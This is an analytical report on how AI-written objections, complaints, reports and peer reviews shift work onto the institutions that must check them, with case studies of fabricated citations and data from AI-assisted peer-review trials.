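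As the firms withdrew, the share of objections that municipalities upheld stayed at about a third and then dipped. That share should have risen if the firms had mostly filed hopeless objections, so the reform seems to have removed sound objections along with unsound ones. The comparison is rough, because a year in which values jump by 17% probably contains more mistakes.

Objections changed the value of fewer than 1% of homes in 2025, which the regulator takes as a sign that valuations are stable. But that figure includes a wrong valuation only if somebody objected to it. The regulator's audits are better evidence. The regulator selected 80 municipalities for closer study and had to repeat all or part of the study at about 15 of them because the first valuations or the data behind them were not good enough.

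More municipalities now also let owners complain by phone, and officials can lower a property's assessed value after a call, without a written objection. Schep (2025), in *Het was een fijn gesprek, maar uw bezwaar is helaas te laat* ("It was a nice chat, but unfortunately your objection is too late"), warns that a call does not extend the six-week deadline. An owner may have a friendly call with a trained official and learn too late that they have lost the right to object. Schep suggests that the call should count as a provisional objection. The Waarderingskamer's *AI handreiking voor de WOZ-uitvoering* (2026) recommends using AI to sort written objections into categories, with a human check in every case.

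### Two objections and a fee

It is difficult to discourage weak objections to property valuations by charging a fee. Suppose a municipality has recorded Anna's small flat as ten square metres too large, and a correction would save her €20 in tax. It has valued Bram's villa correctly, but a lower value would save him €200. Anna's objection has an 80% chance of success, and Bram's has a 10% chance because officials sometimes make mistakes. Objecting is therefore worth €16 on average to Anna and €20 to Bram, so a fee high enough to deter Bram would also deter Anna.

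For example, one person has a sound objection to a municipality's decision and another has an unsound one. Before LLMs, writing an objection took an evening, which each would have paid €25 to avoid, so neither objected. With an LLM, each would pay only €2 to avoid the effort, so both object. The municipality now considers charging a fee to deter the unsound objection.

| Fee | Anna's average gain | Bram's average gain | Who objects |
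|---|---|---|---|
| None | €14 | €18 | Both |
| €16 | −€2 | €2 | Only Bram |
| €20 | −€6 | −€2 | Neither |
| €25, refunded if the objection succeeds | €9 | −€4.50 | Only Anna |

Bram has more money at stake than Anna, so any ordinary fee that deters him will also deter her. At €20, neither of them objects. The municipality's statistics improve because it receives two fewer objections, but its records still list Anna's flat as ten square metres larger than it is.

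A refundable fee works better, since Anna will probably get hers back and Bram probably won't. But Anna has to know that her case is strong. If she thinks her chance is 50%, she expects to lose €4.50, as Bram does, and stays away. People often misjudge their chances. For example, a third of the Americans eligible for a tax credit thought they did not qualify. Anna also needs €25 to spare.

Dutch municipalities are preparing for a requirement to periodically ask owners to check the recorded features of their home before setting its value. This would help Anna more than Bram, because she can correct the floor area in a minute and he has nothing to correct. An LLM could still write Bram a long argument for a lower value, but an official would need much longer to check it than to check a floor area.

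### Consultations and complaints

Officials have more freedom to group the responses they receive in public consultations. In the dataset, German authorities collecting comments on environmental assessments and Japanese authorities consulting on the national energy plan dismissed responses in batches. The Japanese authorities also blocked submissions from certain internet addresses. British councils consulting on local plans adopted AI tools that analyse the sentiment of large numbers of comments.

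When officials dismiss consultation responses in bulk, how much information they lose depends on how they choose which ones to dismiss. A consultation is not a vote, so a thousand copies of one letter add little to the first. Suppose 10,000 responses arrive. Of these, 9,990 repeat a template, and the other ten each contain a new fact, such as that a stream floods where the plan puts houses. If officials group responses by argument, they can still read the ten. If they discard whatever looks AI-written, they can lose the flood warning because the resident asked a chatbot to tidy the letter. A sentiment score has a similar weakness, because it can show that most residents oppose the plan but not that one of them knows about the stream.

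Planning objections also show how a few easily written sentences can create expensive work. BNR, a Dutch radio station, and the trade journal Cobouw asked 35 municipalities, developers, trade associations and lawyers about objections to housing plans, and 20 suspected that people were writing them with AI. In Dagblad010's *AI-gegenereerde bezwaarschriften vertragen de woningbouw* (2026), Fahid Minhas, who directs a developers' association, says an objector can now claim in one letter that the nitrogen permit, the parking and the noise levels are all wrong, and the municipality has to commission new research to show otherwise. Developers benefit from fewer objections, and the 20 respondents only suspected AI use. But premise 3 of the argument for decline fits this case well, because a chatbot doesn't make a noise survey cheaper.

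British public bodies report more complaints and longer ones, with no extra budget, according to TechRadar's *‘Everyone's got a free lawyer'*. Some complaints also cite irrelevant or invented sources, which staff have to look up before replying. Complaints are hard to answer in batches because each person wants an answer about their own case, so a council that receives more of them has to make people wait or read each complaint less carefully.

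### Whom the remedies shut out

Governments responded explicitly to the surges in over half of the 84 cases, mostly in small ways such as publishing guidance on AI use. They added friction in 14 cases, made small changes to the service in 13, and adopted their own AI tools in 21. Schmitz and colleagues expect agencies to add friction by default in an emergency, because they can raise a fee or close an online form in weeks, while rebuilding a service takes years.

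Fees burden people with little money most, and many countries forbid them for welfare applications. Compulsory appointments are hard on people who are ill, work shifts or live far from an office, and the American office closures illustrate the harm that can result. Closing an online channel can hurt disabled people who relied on it, and it removes the help an AI assistant could have given them.

Identity checks are more precise, because they let an agency enforce a limit per person and make it harder for one campaigner to pose as hundreds of people. More than 100 jurisdictions have some form of digital identity, though the quality varies widely. Schmitz and colleagues recommend adding it to the most exposed services before a surge, partly because the agency can then shorten the form by filling in what it already knows. Identity checks work less well for information requests, where a civil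 servant asking about their own department may have good reason to stay anonymous. People without the right documents or a smartphone may also fail the check, and they are often the ones who most need the service.

Fees and per-person limits do little to shorten requests. In the 34 cases where requests became longer or more complex but not more numerous, limiting each person to one request would leave the agency with just as much to read. Some letters to German social courts ran to more than 4,000 pages. Word limits and forms with fields for specific facts would help reduce length, although a person with a complicated case may need more space than the form allows.

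The remedy that shuts out the fewest people is to drop the application and pay everyone whom the records show to be eligible. This works only where the government already holds the facts and the law lets agencies share them. It also raises benefit spending. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions bases its budgets on past take-up, as Schmitz and colleagues note, so those budgets do not cover everyone who is entitled. If take-up of a benefit rose from two thirds of eligible people to all of them, whether through automatic payment or through chatbots, spending would rise by about half. A government unwilling to pay that would have to cut the benefit or narrow eligibility, which usually takes a vote in the legislature.

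## Reports and memos that pass work to the reader

A council can see a surge of letters from outside, but the same problem is harder to see in the reports, briefing notes and minutes that an organisation's own staff write or that it buys from consultants. An LLM can take a few minutes to draft a report that readers need hours to check, so the writer passes work to them.

### Who spends the hours

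Suppose eight people have to read a 15-page report with 30 references before a meeting. Writing it by hand takes 10 hours, including opening every source, and each reader then needs half an hour. An LLM cuts the writing to one hour, but some of the references may be wrong, and checking all 30 at five minutes each takes two and a half hours.

| How the department gets its report | Writer | Each reader | Everyone together |
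|---|---|---|---|
| A person writes it and opens the sources | 10 hours | 0.5 hours | 14 hours |
| An LLM writes it and the writer checks the references | 3.5 hours | 0.5 hours | 7.5 hours |
| An LLM writes it and every reader checks the references | 1 hour | 3 hours | 25 hours |
| An LLM writes it and nobody checks | 1 hour | 0.5 hours | 5 hours |

Using the LLM nearly halves the total time if the writer checks the text. If every reader checks it separately, the department spends almost twice as long as before, and it would lose time with as few as four readers. But the writer saves another two and a half hours by skipping the check, and the 20 hours this takes from the readers don't appear on the writer's timesheet. The option in the last row takes the least time, so a busy department will tend to drift towards it and leave errors undetected.

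In economics, an externality is a cost that falls on someone other than the person who caused it. *AI Slop and the Software Commons* (2026) applies the term to the practice of submitting unchecked AI code for experts to review. The paper draws on 1,154 online posts in which developers complained about this practice. The problem is older than LLMs. For example, a shared calendar saves time for the person who books the meetings, but everyone else has to keep it up to date.

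Better models remove only part of the work that AI-generated reports create for readers, because someone still has to read the accurate ones. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the software tool curl, said in October 2026 that invented security reports had largely stopped but that accurate AI-assisted ones still arrived in large numbers.

### The workslop survey

In September 2025, *Harvard Business Review* published a survey by BetterUp, a company that sells workplace coaching, and Stanford University's Social Media Lab. The researchers coined the word "workslop" for AI-generated work that looks finished but lacks the substance to move a task forward. Gizmodo quotes them as arguing that workslop "transfers the effort from creator to receiver."

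According to BetterUp, 1,150 full-time American desk workers answered the online survey in August and September 2025. BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork* reports that 40 per cent had received workslop in the previous month and that each incident took about two hours to deal with. BetterUp estimates the cost at $186 a month per employee, or $9 million a year for a company of 10,000 people. Recipients also said they now saw the senders as less creative, capable and reliable, according to 404 Media's *AI ‘Workslop’ Is Killing Productivity and Making Workers Miserable*.

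These figures are based on people's memories and guesses. Nobody examined the documents, so a recipient may have blamed AI for a bad memo that a colleague wrote without it. Colleagues also sent each other bad memos before 2022, and without an earlier survey there is no way to tell how much of the two hours is new.

The $9 million annual cost is consistent with the $186 monthly cost only if the $186 applies to the 40% of employees who received workslop, because $186 × 12 months × 4,000 people is about $8.9 million. The average across all 10,000 employees is about $74 a month.

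BetterUp also has an interest in the result, since it presents its own platform as the remedy. Its publications give different sample sizes, and *The hidden cost of AI “workslop”* gives 1,004.

Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?*, cite slightly different figures for American desk workers, with 38% receiving workslop and spending 3.4 hours a month on it. Taken at face value, these figures imply a modest loss of time, about 2% of a full-time month for recipients and under 1% averaged over everyone. The survey doesn't count the time senders saved, so it can't show whether a typical company gained or lost overall.

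### What recipients complain about

Choudhuri and colleagues' own survey of 1,534 Microsoft employees avoids one of these weaknesses because the researchers didn't suggest the complaint to respondents. They asked an open question about what counts as good or bad practice when a co-worker uses AI on work that reaches you, and about 990 people answered. Three AI models sorted the answers into categories that two of the researchers had approved.

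Almost two thirds (63.6%) said that the sender should at least read and verify the work before passing it on. Without being asked, 18.9% complained that unchecked or needlessly long text makes work for the recipient. Another 15% described looking for signs that a person had reviewed a text, and losing trust in the sender when they found none. A few objected to documents that came with a note saying AI had written them and asking the recipient to verify them. One said it was as if the sender were "subcontracting the work to ME!"

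The 18.9% is the share who thought of this problem when asked about manners, so it doesn't measure how often the problem happens. Microsoft sells AI tools and encourages its staff to use them, so its offices may be unusual. One respondent admitted to passing on raw AI output because the company told staff to use the tools. In *Technostress in the Age of AI* (2026), which covers software workers, one worker said managers now expected everything faster and handed out more work. A sender under that pressure has even less time to check AI output.

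Programmers notice the extra work sooner than most office staff, because many teams require a colleague to review new code before anyone uses it. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey of people who review code, 60.7% of respondents called low-effort AI submissions from newcomers a problem, though only 25.9% called them a major one. A developer in *Technostress in the Age of AI* said reviewing AI code that looked correct but contained subtle errors took longer than writing the feature from scratch. Others in that study said AI had made their work easier. *The Fast and Spurious* (2025) reports that developers spend more effort reviewing what colleagues produce with AI, and that long-winded output adds to that effort.

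All of this evidence relies on self-reported time. A company could get better evidence by giving an AI writing tool to randomly chosen teams and logging the hours of both the writers and their readers for several months.

### When faster drafts lengthen the queue

A manager who measures only the average time per task can miss the harm from AI drafts, even with perfect records. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, show why with a standard formula for waiting lines. In their model, a team either does each task by hand or checks an AI draft. Some errors get past the check and need repair later.

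In a hypothetical small claims office, cases arrive at random, one every two hours on average. By hand, each case takes exactly an hour. With an AI draft, checking takes 18 minutes, but one draft in 20 has an error that takes another eight hours to fix. The average staff time per case falls from 60 minutes to 42, yet the average wait before anyone starts on a case rises from 30 minutes to about 81, because other cases have to wait during the long repairs.

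The result changes in an office close to its limit. If 19 cases arrive every 20 hours, the wait is nine and a half hours when the work is done by hand and about five with AI drafts. At that load, the saving in average time matters more than the occasional lost day.

The model also explains why busy people check less. A minute spent on one draft delays every other case in the queue, so when the queue is longer, a draft has to look riskier before it is worth checking. Kuhle's model of journals has the same feature.

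Bartolucci and Vivo assume that an error always comes back to the team that missed it. Many errors in reports come back to a different department or never come back, so the people checking the reports have even less reason to be careful than in the model. The model contains no measured error rates, but it weakens the usual evidence that AI saves organisations time. A review that Bartolucci and Vivo cite found productivity gains of 15% to 30% in field experiments, but such studies mostly measure the speed or quality of individual tasks rather than the effect on everyone's work.

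### Studies that do not exist

In December 2024, Australia's employment department hired Deloitte, one of the largest consulting firms, to review a computer system that automatically penalises jobseekers. The department published the report on 4 July 2025, according to City AM's *Deloitte refunds Australian government after AI ‘made up citations’ in report*. Several of the references were false, which became public in August after Christopher Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed them and alerted the press.

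The Deloitte report cited three academic works that don't exist and included a made-up quotation from a federal court judgment, according to PQ Magazine's *AI errors ‘star’ in Deloitte report*. The department quietly posted a corrected version in early October, and Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee. Fortune (2025) puts the full fee at US$290,000 (about A$440,000).

Rudge argued that nobody could trust the recommendations any longer, because Deloitte had used AI in the analysis behind them without disclosing it. The department left the recommendations unchanged. Some of the findings may well be right, but a reader can't tell which without redoing the work the department had paid Deloitte to do.

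In May 2025, the US government published the *Make America Healthy Again* report on chronic disease in children, from a commission led by the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. About a week later, the news organisation NOTUS found that seven of the report's sources did not appear to exist (Undark, *'Make America Healthy Again' Report Cites Nonexistent Studies*, 2025). The epidemiologist Katherine Keyes learned from a reporter that she was listed as the first author of one of the seven. The White House press secretary spoke of "formatting issues" (Michigan Public, *White House acknowledges problems in RFK Jr.'s 'Make America Healthy Again' report*, 2025).

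The NOTUS reporters spent five days on the 522 references, according to Gizmodo's *RFK Jr.’s ‘Make America Healthy Again’ Report Cites Fake Studies*. That is a little under five minutes each for one person working full time. An official who checked 50 references at random would have spent about four hours and had an even chance of finding at least one of the seven fake studies. The commission could have learned that something was wrong with much less work than the reporters did.

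The government then replaced the invented references with real ones that supported the findings and reworded some of the findings, according to Tuquero (2025) at the fact-checking site PolitiFact. This made the reference list accurate, but the authors had reached their conclusions before finding these studies, and a reader who checked only the corrected version would have no reason to suspect that.

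Kennedy's department, Health and Human Services (HHS), had a similar problem in 2026, this time with documents that money depended on. On 23 June it published new rules for grants to prevent teenage pregnancy. The rules favoured teaching abstinence, and three days later the department ended most of the existing grants. The grant holders' lawyers (Torcello, Talmor and colleagues, 2026, *Plaintiffs’ Motion for 5 U.S.C. § 705 Stay and Preliminary Injunction*) told the court that organisations had already begun laying off staff and closing programmes.

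Federal judge Christopher Cooper looked at seven articles cited in the grant notices. Two appeared to be invented and three others weren't in the journals named, according to Techdirt's *Court Tells HHS To Stop Using AI To Cite Fake Studies* (2026). Cooper called such errors a hallmark of AI-generated citations, though that is not a finding that HHS had used AI. Looking up one of the seven at random would have exposed a problem about 70% of the time.

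Cooper temporarily blocked the policy on 19 August, eight weeks after the notices came out, partly because of the references. He also ruled that the department couldn't impose grant conditions that Congress had not intended (Education Week, 2026). Without a lawsuit, the grant holders would have had to follow the notices, whatever they thought of the evidence.

Private firms' own publications have had the same trouble. KPMG, another large consulting firm, withdrew a report on AI in June 2026 after the bank UBS, Britain's National Health Service and others denied its claims about how they used AI, according to *KPMG pulled its AI report* (Constantin, 2026). The report had been public since the previous year (Moon, 2026, *A report on the benefits of AI*). GPTZero, which sells AI detectors, attributed the errors to AI.

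A second Deloitte report, on healthcare staff shortages in Newfoundland and Labrador, Canada, credited real researchers with studies that don't exist, according to Paoli (2025) in *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*. *The Independent*, a local news outlet, later obtained emails showing that Deloitte had helped the government write its response to the outlet's investigation. A watchdog has said it cannot investigate, according to Brake (2026) in *Watchdog says it can’t investigate Deloitte over use of AI*.

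In each case, the errors were found only after publication, mostly because someone outside had a particular reason to look. Rudge knew the field, the NOTUS reporters were looking for a story, and UBS knew its own activities. Clients who catch a false reference in a draft rarely announce it, so these cases can't show how often internal checks work. They do show that a large fee and a well-known name don't guarantee that anyone opened the sources.

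### Do people check polished text less?

The officials who accepted these reports may simply have been short of time. They may also have become less careful, as experiments suggest people do when a machine is usually right.

Before ChatGPT existed, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, then a doctoral researcher at Columbia University, tested whether people become less careful when the AI helping them is better. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), he hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 CVs each. Some received recommendations from an AI system, and he randomly varied how good the system was. The recruiters with the better AI judged candidates less accurately than those with the worse one, spent less time on each CV, and were more likely to accept the recommendation automatically.

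Better AI can lead to more errors getting through if readers check its work less carefully. Suppose 10 out of 100 draft reports contain a serious error and a wary reader catches 8, so 2 get through. A new model makes the error in only 4 drafts out of 100, but the reader has stopped worrying and catches only one in five, so about 3 get through. If the model improves further, to 2 bad drafts in 100, fewer than 2 get through even if the reader is still inattentive. More errors get through when the share that readers miss grows by a larger factor than the error rate shrinks.

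In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer, and a chatbot that they had secretly set to be right on some puzzles and wrong on others. In the first experiment, people with the chatbot did 25 percentage points better than people without it when it was right, and 15 points worse when it was wrong. Using it also made them more confident, even after errors. Paying people for correct answers and telling them how they had done did not remove the effect.

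On these numbers, using the chatbot is worthwhile if it is right more than about 38% of the time. Current models are right far more often than that on most questions, so relying on them is usually sensible. But institutions read some documents precisely to catch the rare case that is wrong.

Readers also learn less when they don't have to put the material together themselves. In seven experiments with more than 10,000 people, Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun had participants learn about a topic from either an LLM's summary or ordinary web links, then write advice about it (*Experimental evidence of the effects of large language models versus web search on depth of learning*, 2025). Those who read summaries felt less invested in their advice, which was sparser and less original, and other people were less likely to follow it. This was true even when the underlying facts were the same. A board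 member who reads a one-page AI summary of a 60-page report may know the main facts but struggle to ask a good question about them.

Telling readers more about how the AI works doesn't reliably stop them from relying on it too much. Choudhuri and colleagues cite research in which explanations made people more willing to accept AI advice whether or not it was correct. Asking people to think for themselves first did reduce over-reliance, though they liked the tool less. *Who Thinks First?* (2026) describes a writing assistant based on this idea that gives direct answers only after the user has written 200 words that meet certain criteria. A committee could similarly have members write down their own views before they see a recommendation.

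None of these experiments compares how carefully people check a polished report and a rough one. In the Microsoft survey, one employee complained that a confident tone hides the fact that nobody has checked the specifics. Yet 76 respondents treated stock AI phrasing as a sign that nobody had reviewed the text, which suggests that they would read it more warily. Fluent text may therefore make readers less careful only when it doesn't sound like a chatbot. Some respondents thought that good AI use should leave no trace, and the more senders achieve that, the less readers can learn from the style.

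### Expertise and reports written for the file

The law professors Woodrow Hartzog and Jessica Silbey, of Boston University, argue in *How AI Destroys Institutions* that the damage goes beyond careless use because the design of AI systems is incompatible with institutions such as courts, universities and the press. Institutions depend on people who have expertise, decide through recognised procedures, and deal with one another. According to the summary by Hendrix (2026), in *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions*, AI weakens all three even when it works as intended.

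Writing reports helps officials build expertise. An official who spends three weeks reviewing a benefits system reads the case files, argues with colleagues and finds out where the rules go wrong. If an LLM writes the review in an afternoon, the department gets the document but not an official who understands the system. This would be true even if every reference were correct, so the objection is harder to answer than complaints about invented studies.

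One reply is that many reports never had that effect, because staff wrote them only to meet a requirement. They adapted last year's version, and download figures from the World Bank and the UN suggest that nobody read the result. Letting an LLM write these reports frees staff for work that somebody needs.

The reply is convincing for documents that teach neither the writer nor the reader anything, though an organisation would save more by no longer requiring them. It is less convincing for reports that few people read but whose writers had to find something out. Download counts can't distinguish the two kinds, because someone may have visited a failing hospital in order to write a report that nobody read.

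Hartzog and Silbey's claim that AI is incompatible with institutions is harder to defend. An official who spends three weeks researching a report and then uses an LLM to tidy it keeps all the understanding gained from the research. So far, the evidence on whether officials will keep doing the research is mostly indirect. Melumad and Yun's experiments are consistent with the worry that they won't, but each covered a single task. Choudhuri and colleagues cite research that links routine, trusting use of AI to weaker unaided judgment among experts, though the link may partly reflect which experts choose to rely on AI.

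A document written for the file may still have readers later, such as an auditor after a project fails or a judge in a lawsuit. The HHS grant notices cited research to justify a decision the department seems to have already made, and perhaps nobody there expected anyone to look up the articles. Two months later, the notices were evidence in federal court.

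## Reading done by machines

An LLM can draft or read a report in minutes. If it could also check one that quickly, premise 3 of the argument for decline (that the effort of checking has not fallen as fast as the effort of writing) would be false, and institutions could keep up with the text they receive.

Machines come closer to careful reading on some tasks than on others. Sorting puts documents into groups or queues. Summarising means describing what a document contains so that people don't have to read it. Finding errors means looking for false claims, faulty calculations and missing sources. Judging worth means deciding whether a sound document deserves publication or funding.

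Suppose a reviewer spends four hours on a paper, two looking for errors and two working out whether the result matters. If software found every error instantly, the review would still take two hours. Reviewing would be twice as fast, which isn't enough to keep up with writing that is twenty times as fast.

### Official AI reviews at AAAI

The largest trial of machine reading so far took place at the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). The conference received more than 30,000 initial submissions, about twice as many as the year before, and needed over 28,000 people to review them and oversee the reviewing. The organisers gave one official AI review to each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review, as they describe in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026).

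An LLM reviewed each paper in five stages, covering the problem it addressed, the presentation, the experiments, the correctness of the mathematics and algorithms, and the significance of the results. It could run short programs to test calculations and search the web for earlier work. It then drafted a review, checked it for claims the paper didn't support, and revised it. The whole batch took less than a day and cost under $1 a paper, which OpenAI covered with free credits. Each paper also had at least two human reviews. The AI review was clearly labelled, gave no score and did not replace any human reviewer.

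Authors and committee members returned 5,834 survey responses, about 2,000 of them on AI reviews and the rest on human ones. On a scale from −2 to 2 points, they rated AI reviews higher than human reviews on six of nine criteria. The biggest gaps were in spotting technical errors (0.67) and raising points nobody had considered (0.61). They also thought AI reviews were more likely to dwell on minor issues and to contain technical errors. Authors returned only 575 ratings of AI reviews, about one for every 40 papers, so people with strong views may be overrepresented.

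Among committee members, 46.6% agreed that the AI review had found problems a human reviewer would struggle to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it had missed points a human would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said it had changed their view of the paper. Some respondents complained that the reviews were too long. The trial shows that a conference can produce AI reviews cheaply, but it didn't test whether they reduce anyone's work, and committee members had an extra document to read for every paper.

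### Finding errors

Biswas and colleagues also measured how many errors their system catches, by having an LLM plant 783 errors, one at a time, in copies of papers from the previous year's conference. The system's reviews pointed out 64% of these errors, compared with 43% when they simply asked an LLM for a review. The system caught about three quarters of the errors in correctness and experiments, but only 45% of those concerning a paper's significance. The LLM had noticed 53% of the significance errors in the stage that dealt with them, but some were lost when it condensed its notes into the final review. A summary for an official could lose information in the same way.

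No human reviewers took the same test. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment at a machine learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews pointed out a flaw that the experimenters had inserted. The two results aren't directly comparable. In the AAAI test, LLMs planted the errors and judged whether the reviews caught them, so the test may favour the kinds of error that LLMs notice. Still, human reviewers seem bad enough at finding inserted errors that a machine could help without being very good at it.

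Authors' own accounts are better evidence that machines find real errors, because authors know their proofs and have no reason to invent mistakes in them. Google gave authors an AI tool that commented on their papers before submission to two 2026 conferences, STOC (theoretical computer science) and ICML (machine learning). *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) reports that one in ten of the 124 STOC authors surveyed, and more than one in three of the 733 ICML authors, said the tool had found a significant error in a theoretical result, one that took over an hour to fix. STOC reviewers rarely check a whole proof, so many of these errors would probably have gone unnoticed.

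But only 56% of the STOC authors and 65% of the ICML authors said the feedback was mostly or entirely factual. An author can often dismiss a false alarm in a few minutes, while an editor may have to ask an expert, so the feedback is less useful to a journal than to an author.

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) looked beyond computer science, asking 45 scientists to rate 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. The scientists marked whether each criticism was correct, important and supported by enough evidence. On a combined measure, an AI reviewer based on GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, compared with 48.2% for each paper's highest-rated human reviewer. AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the highest-rated human did, but their correct ones were more often important and well supported.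 About a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms did not appear in any human review.

The comparison somewhat favors the AI reviewers. They could make at most five criticisms per paper and made 4.2 on average, while human reviews contained 8.8. If the combined measure is the share of criticisms that passed on all three counts, an AI review contained about two and a half good criticisms and a good human review perhaps four. A reviewer limited to five criticisms can also leave out the weak ones. Every paper in the study was good enough for a strong journal to publish, so the results may not hold for the weak papers that take up much of editors' time.

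Premise 3 therefore looks doubtful for the search for errors, which now takes very little effort. But someone still has to check whether each warning is correct. When Liu and colleagues tested an AI checker on legal citations, more than half of its warnings were probably false. If a tool takes a few minutes to flag ten possible errors in a paper, and an expert needs 15 minutes to check each one, the checking takes two and a half hours.

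### Judging worth

The most common complaint about the AAAI reviews was that they judged a paper's novelty, significance and impact badly. LLMs also do poorly in tests where they must give a verdict.

Verma (2026), in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*, describes giving six OpenAI models 137 papers from a 2017 computational linguistics conference, along with its instructions to reviewers. Four of the models accepted nearly every paper, and the other two, o3 and GPT-5, accepted about two thirds. The conference had accepted less than a quarter of its submissions. The models had no target acceptance rate, whereas human reviewers know that most papers are rejected. A model that accepts too many papers could still be useful if it ranked them well, because a conference could accept only the top quarter.

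*SoundnessBench* (2026) suggests that models are too generous and also have trouble telling sound research proposals from unsound ones. It compared models' judgments of proposals with experts' opinions on 327 of them. The models approved about 65% of the unsound proposals and 91% of the sound ones. With harsher instructions, they rejected about 85% of the unsound proposals, but a combined measure of accuracy on both groups rose only from 48.7% to 56.6%, so they must also have rejected many more of the sound ones. The harsher instructions did more to make the models stricter than to help them tell the two groups apart.

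Some reviewers at the 2026 ICLR conference submitted AI-written reviews as their own. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, compared these with human reviews for 8,015 papers that had both. In a random pair of one accepted and one rejected paper, the accepted paper had the higher average human score about 82% of the time and the higher average AI score about 71% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The comparison slightly favours human reviewers, because the chairs who made the decisions saw these reviews and may have ignored those that looked AI-written.

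Judging proposed research is harder still. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether LLMs can tell which of two proposals for AI safety research (work on keeping AI systems from causing harm) experienced researchers prefer. An LLM wrote the proposals. Researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues then kept only judgments that the researchers were strongly confident in and proposal pairs whose scores differed by at least two points out of five, which left 92 pairs. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of them. Baig and colleagues estimate that another experienced researcher would agree on 77%.

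With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, and most models did not do clearly better than guessing. The human figure is also uncertain because it combines scores that different people gave to the two proposals in a pair. Another researcher had scored both proposals in only 50 pairs, and agreement on those was 83%.

Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. If those pairs are among the 92, it got only about 4 of the other 18 right. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that, when two proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how well each proposal answers it.

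Doing well at other tasks doesn't seem to make a model good at choosing between proposals. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol were among the best models in general tests of AI agents, but they scored near chance on this task.

The experts also agreed much less often on less clear-cut cases. Before any discussion or filtering, they agreed on only 53% of comparisons. Funders cannot leave out the hard cases, and their panels have the most trouble with proposals of similar quality. For many of those, there may be no expert consensus for a model to match.

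### Sorting what people send

Agreement with a careful human reader can be a misleading test of sorting, even though sorting seems like the easiest task. In the example of a consultation with 10,000 responses, only ten of which contained a new fact, a tool that put those ten in with the copied letters would agree with the reader on 99.9% of the responses but hide everything the officials needed to learn.

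A better test would be to plant unusual comments among ordinary ones and count how many reach an official, much as Biswas and colleagues planted errors in papers.

Sorting mistakes also matter less if someone eventually reads everything. A complaint in the wrong queue gets a late answer, while a paper that a machine has marked for rejection may never reach an editor. According to Baumann and colleagues, ICLR 2026 used LLMs to screen papers before review, but conferences rarely disclose this, so authors can't easily challenge a bad decision.

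### Reviewers that agree too much

When one reviewer misses an error, another may catch it if the two tend to miss different errors. Suppose three AI reviewers each miss 36% of errors, as the AAAI system did. If their misses are unrelated, only about 5% of errors will get past all three. If they always miss the same errors, 36% will, the same as with one reviewer.

Real AI reviewers fall between these extremes but are more alike than human reviewers. In the study of *Nature*-family papers by Kim, Yoon and colleagues, pairs of AI reviewers overlapped in 21% of their criticisms, compared with 3% for pairs of human reviewers. Baumann and colleagues generated AI reviews of 60 ICLR papers and found that they repeated stock phrases. One questioning phrase appeared in a Claude-based reviewer's reviews of 22% of the papers, while the most common phrase in human reviews appeared for fewer than 1%.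 The AI reviewers' scores also correlated more strongly with one another (0.49) than with human scores (0.15). A low correlation with human scores doesn't by itself show that AI reviews are bad, since two human committees at NeurIPS also disagreed on many papers.

AI reviewers are also easy to fool. Baumann and colleagues found that superficial changes to a paper, which left the science the same, could raise the scores AI reviewers gave it. Human reviewers have weaknesses too, but an author usually gets a different reviewer next time, while a weakness in a popular model is present at every journal that relies on it. The AAAI reviews had no scores, so authors had less to gain from gaming them, but some respondents still worried that authors would start writing for the AI.

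### How a shared error can capture a literature

People who can't read a whole literature can ask an AI to summarise it. Kuhle models how correlated errors affect these summaries. Correlated errors are mistakes that many documents or readers share because they come from the same source.

Suppose many papers address a question with two possible answers, and a summary reports the majority view. Some papers are careful, and each has an independent 80% chance of being right. The rest adopt one AI model's answer without any independent work, so they are all right or all wrong. If every paper is careful, about 80% of them will be right, so the summary is almost certainly correct even though each paper has a one in five chance of being wrong.

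Papers that repeat the AI do no harm when it is right, but when it is wrong, only the careful papers can be correct. If a share *s* of papers copy the AI, correct papers then make up 0.8 × (1 − *s*) of the total, which falls to half when *s* reaches 37.5%. Beyond that, the summary repeats the AI's mistake, and Kuhle calls the consensus captured.

The threshold falls if a journal also uses the AI as a referee. In Kuhle's model, the AI referee accepts every paper that agrees with its answer and only some of the papers that disagree. When the AI is wrong, every paper it rejects is correct. The table shows what happens to 100 papers in that case.

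| Papers that repeat the AI | Disagreeing papers accepted | Correct papers published | Wrong papers published | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | All | 56 | 44 | Right |
| 40 | All | 48 | 52 | Wrong |
| 15 | Half | 34 | 32 | Right |
| 20 | Half | 32 | 36 | Wrong |
| 0 | One in five | 16 | 20 | Wrong |

If the referee accepts half of the disagreeing papers, the threshold falls from 37.5% to about 17%. If it accepts fewer than a quarter, the summary repeats the AI's mistake even when nobody used the AI to write a paper.

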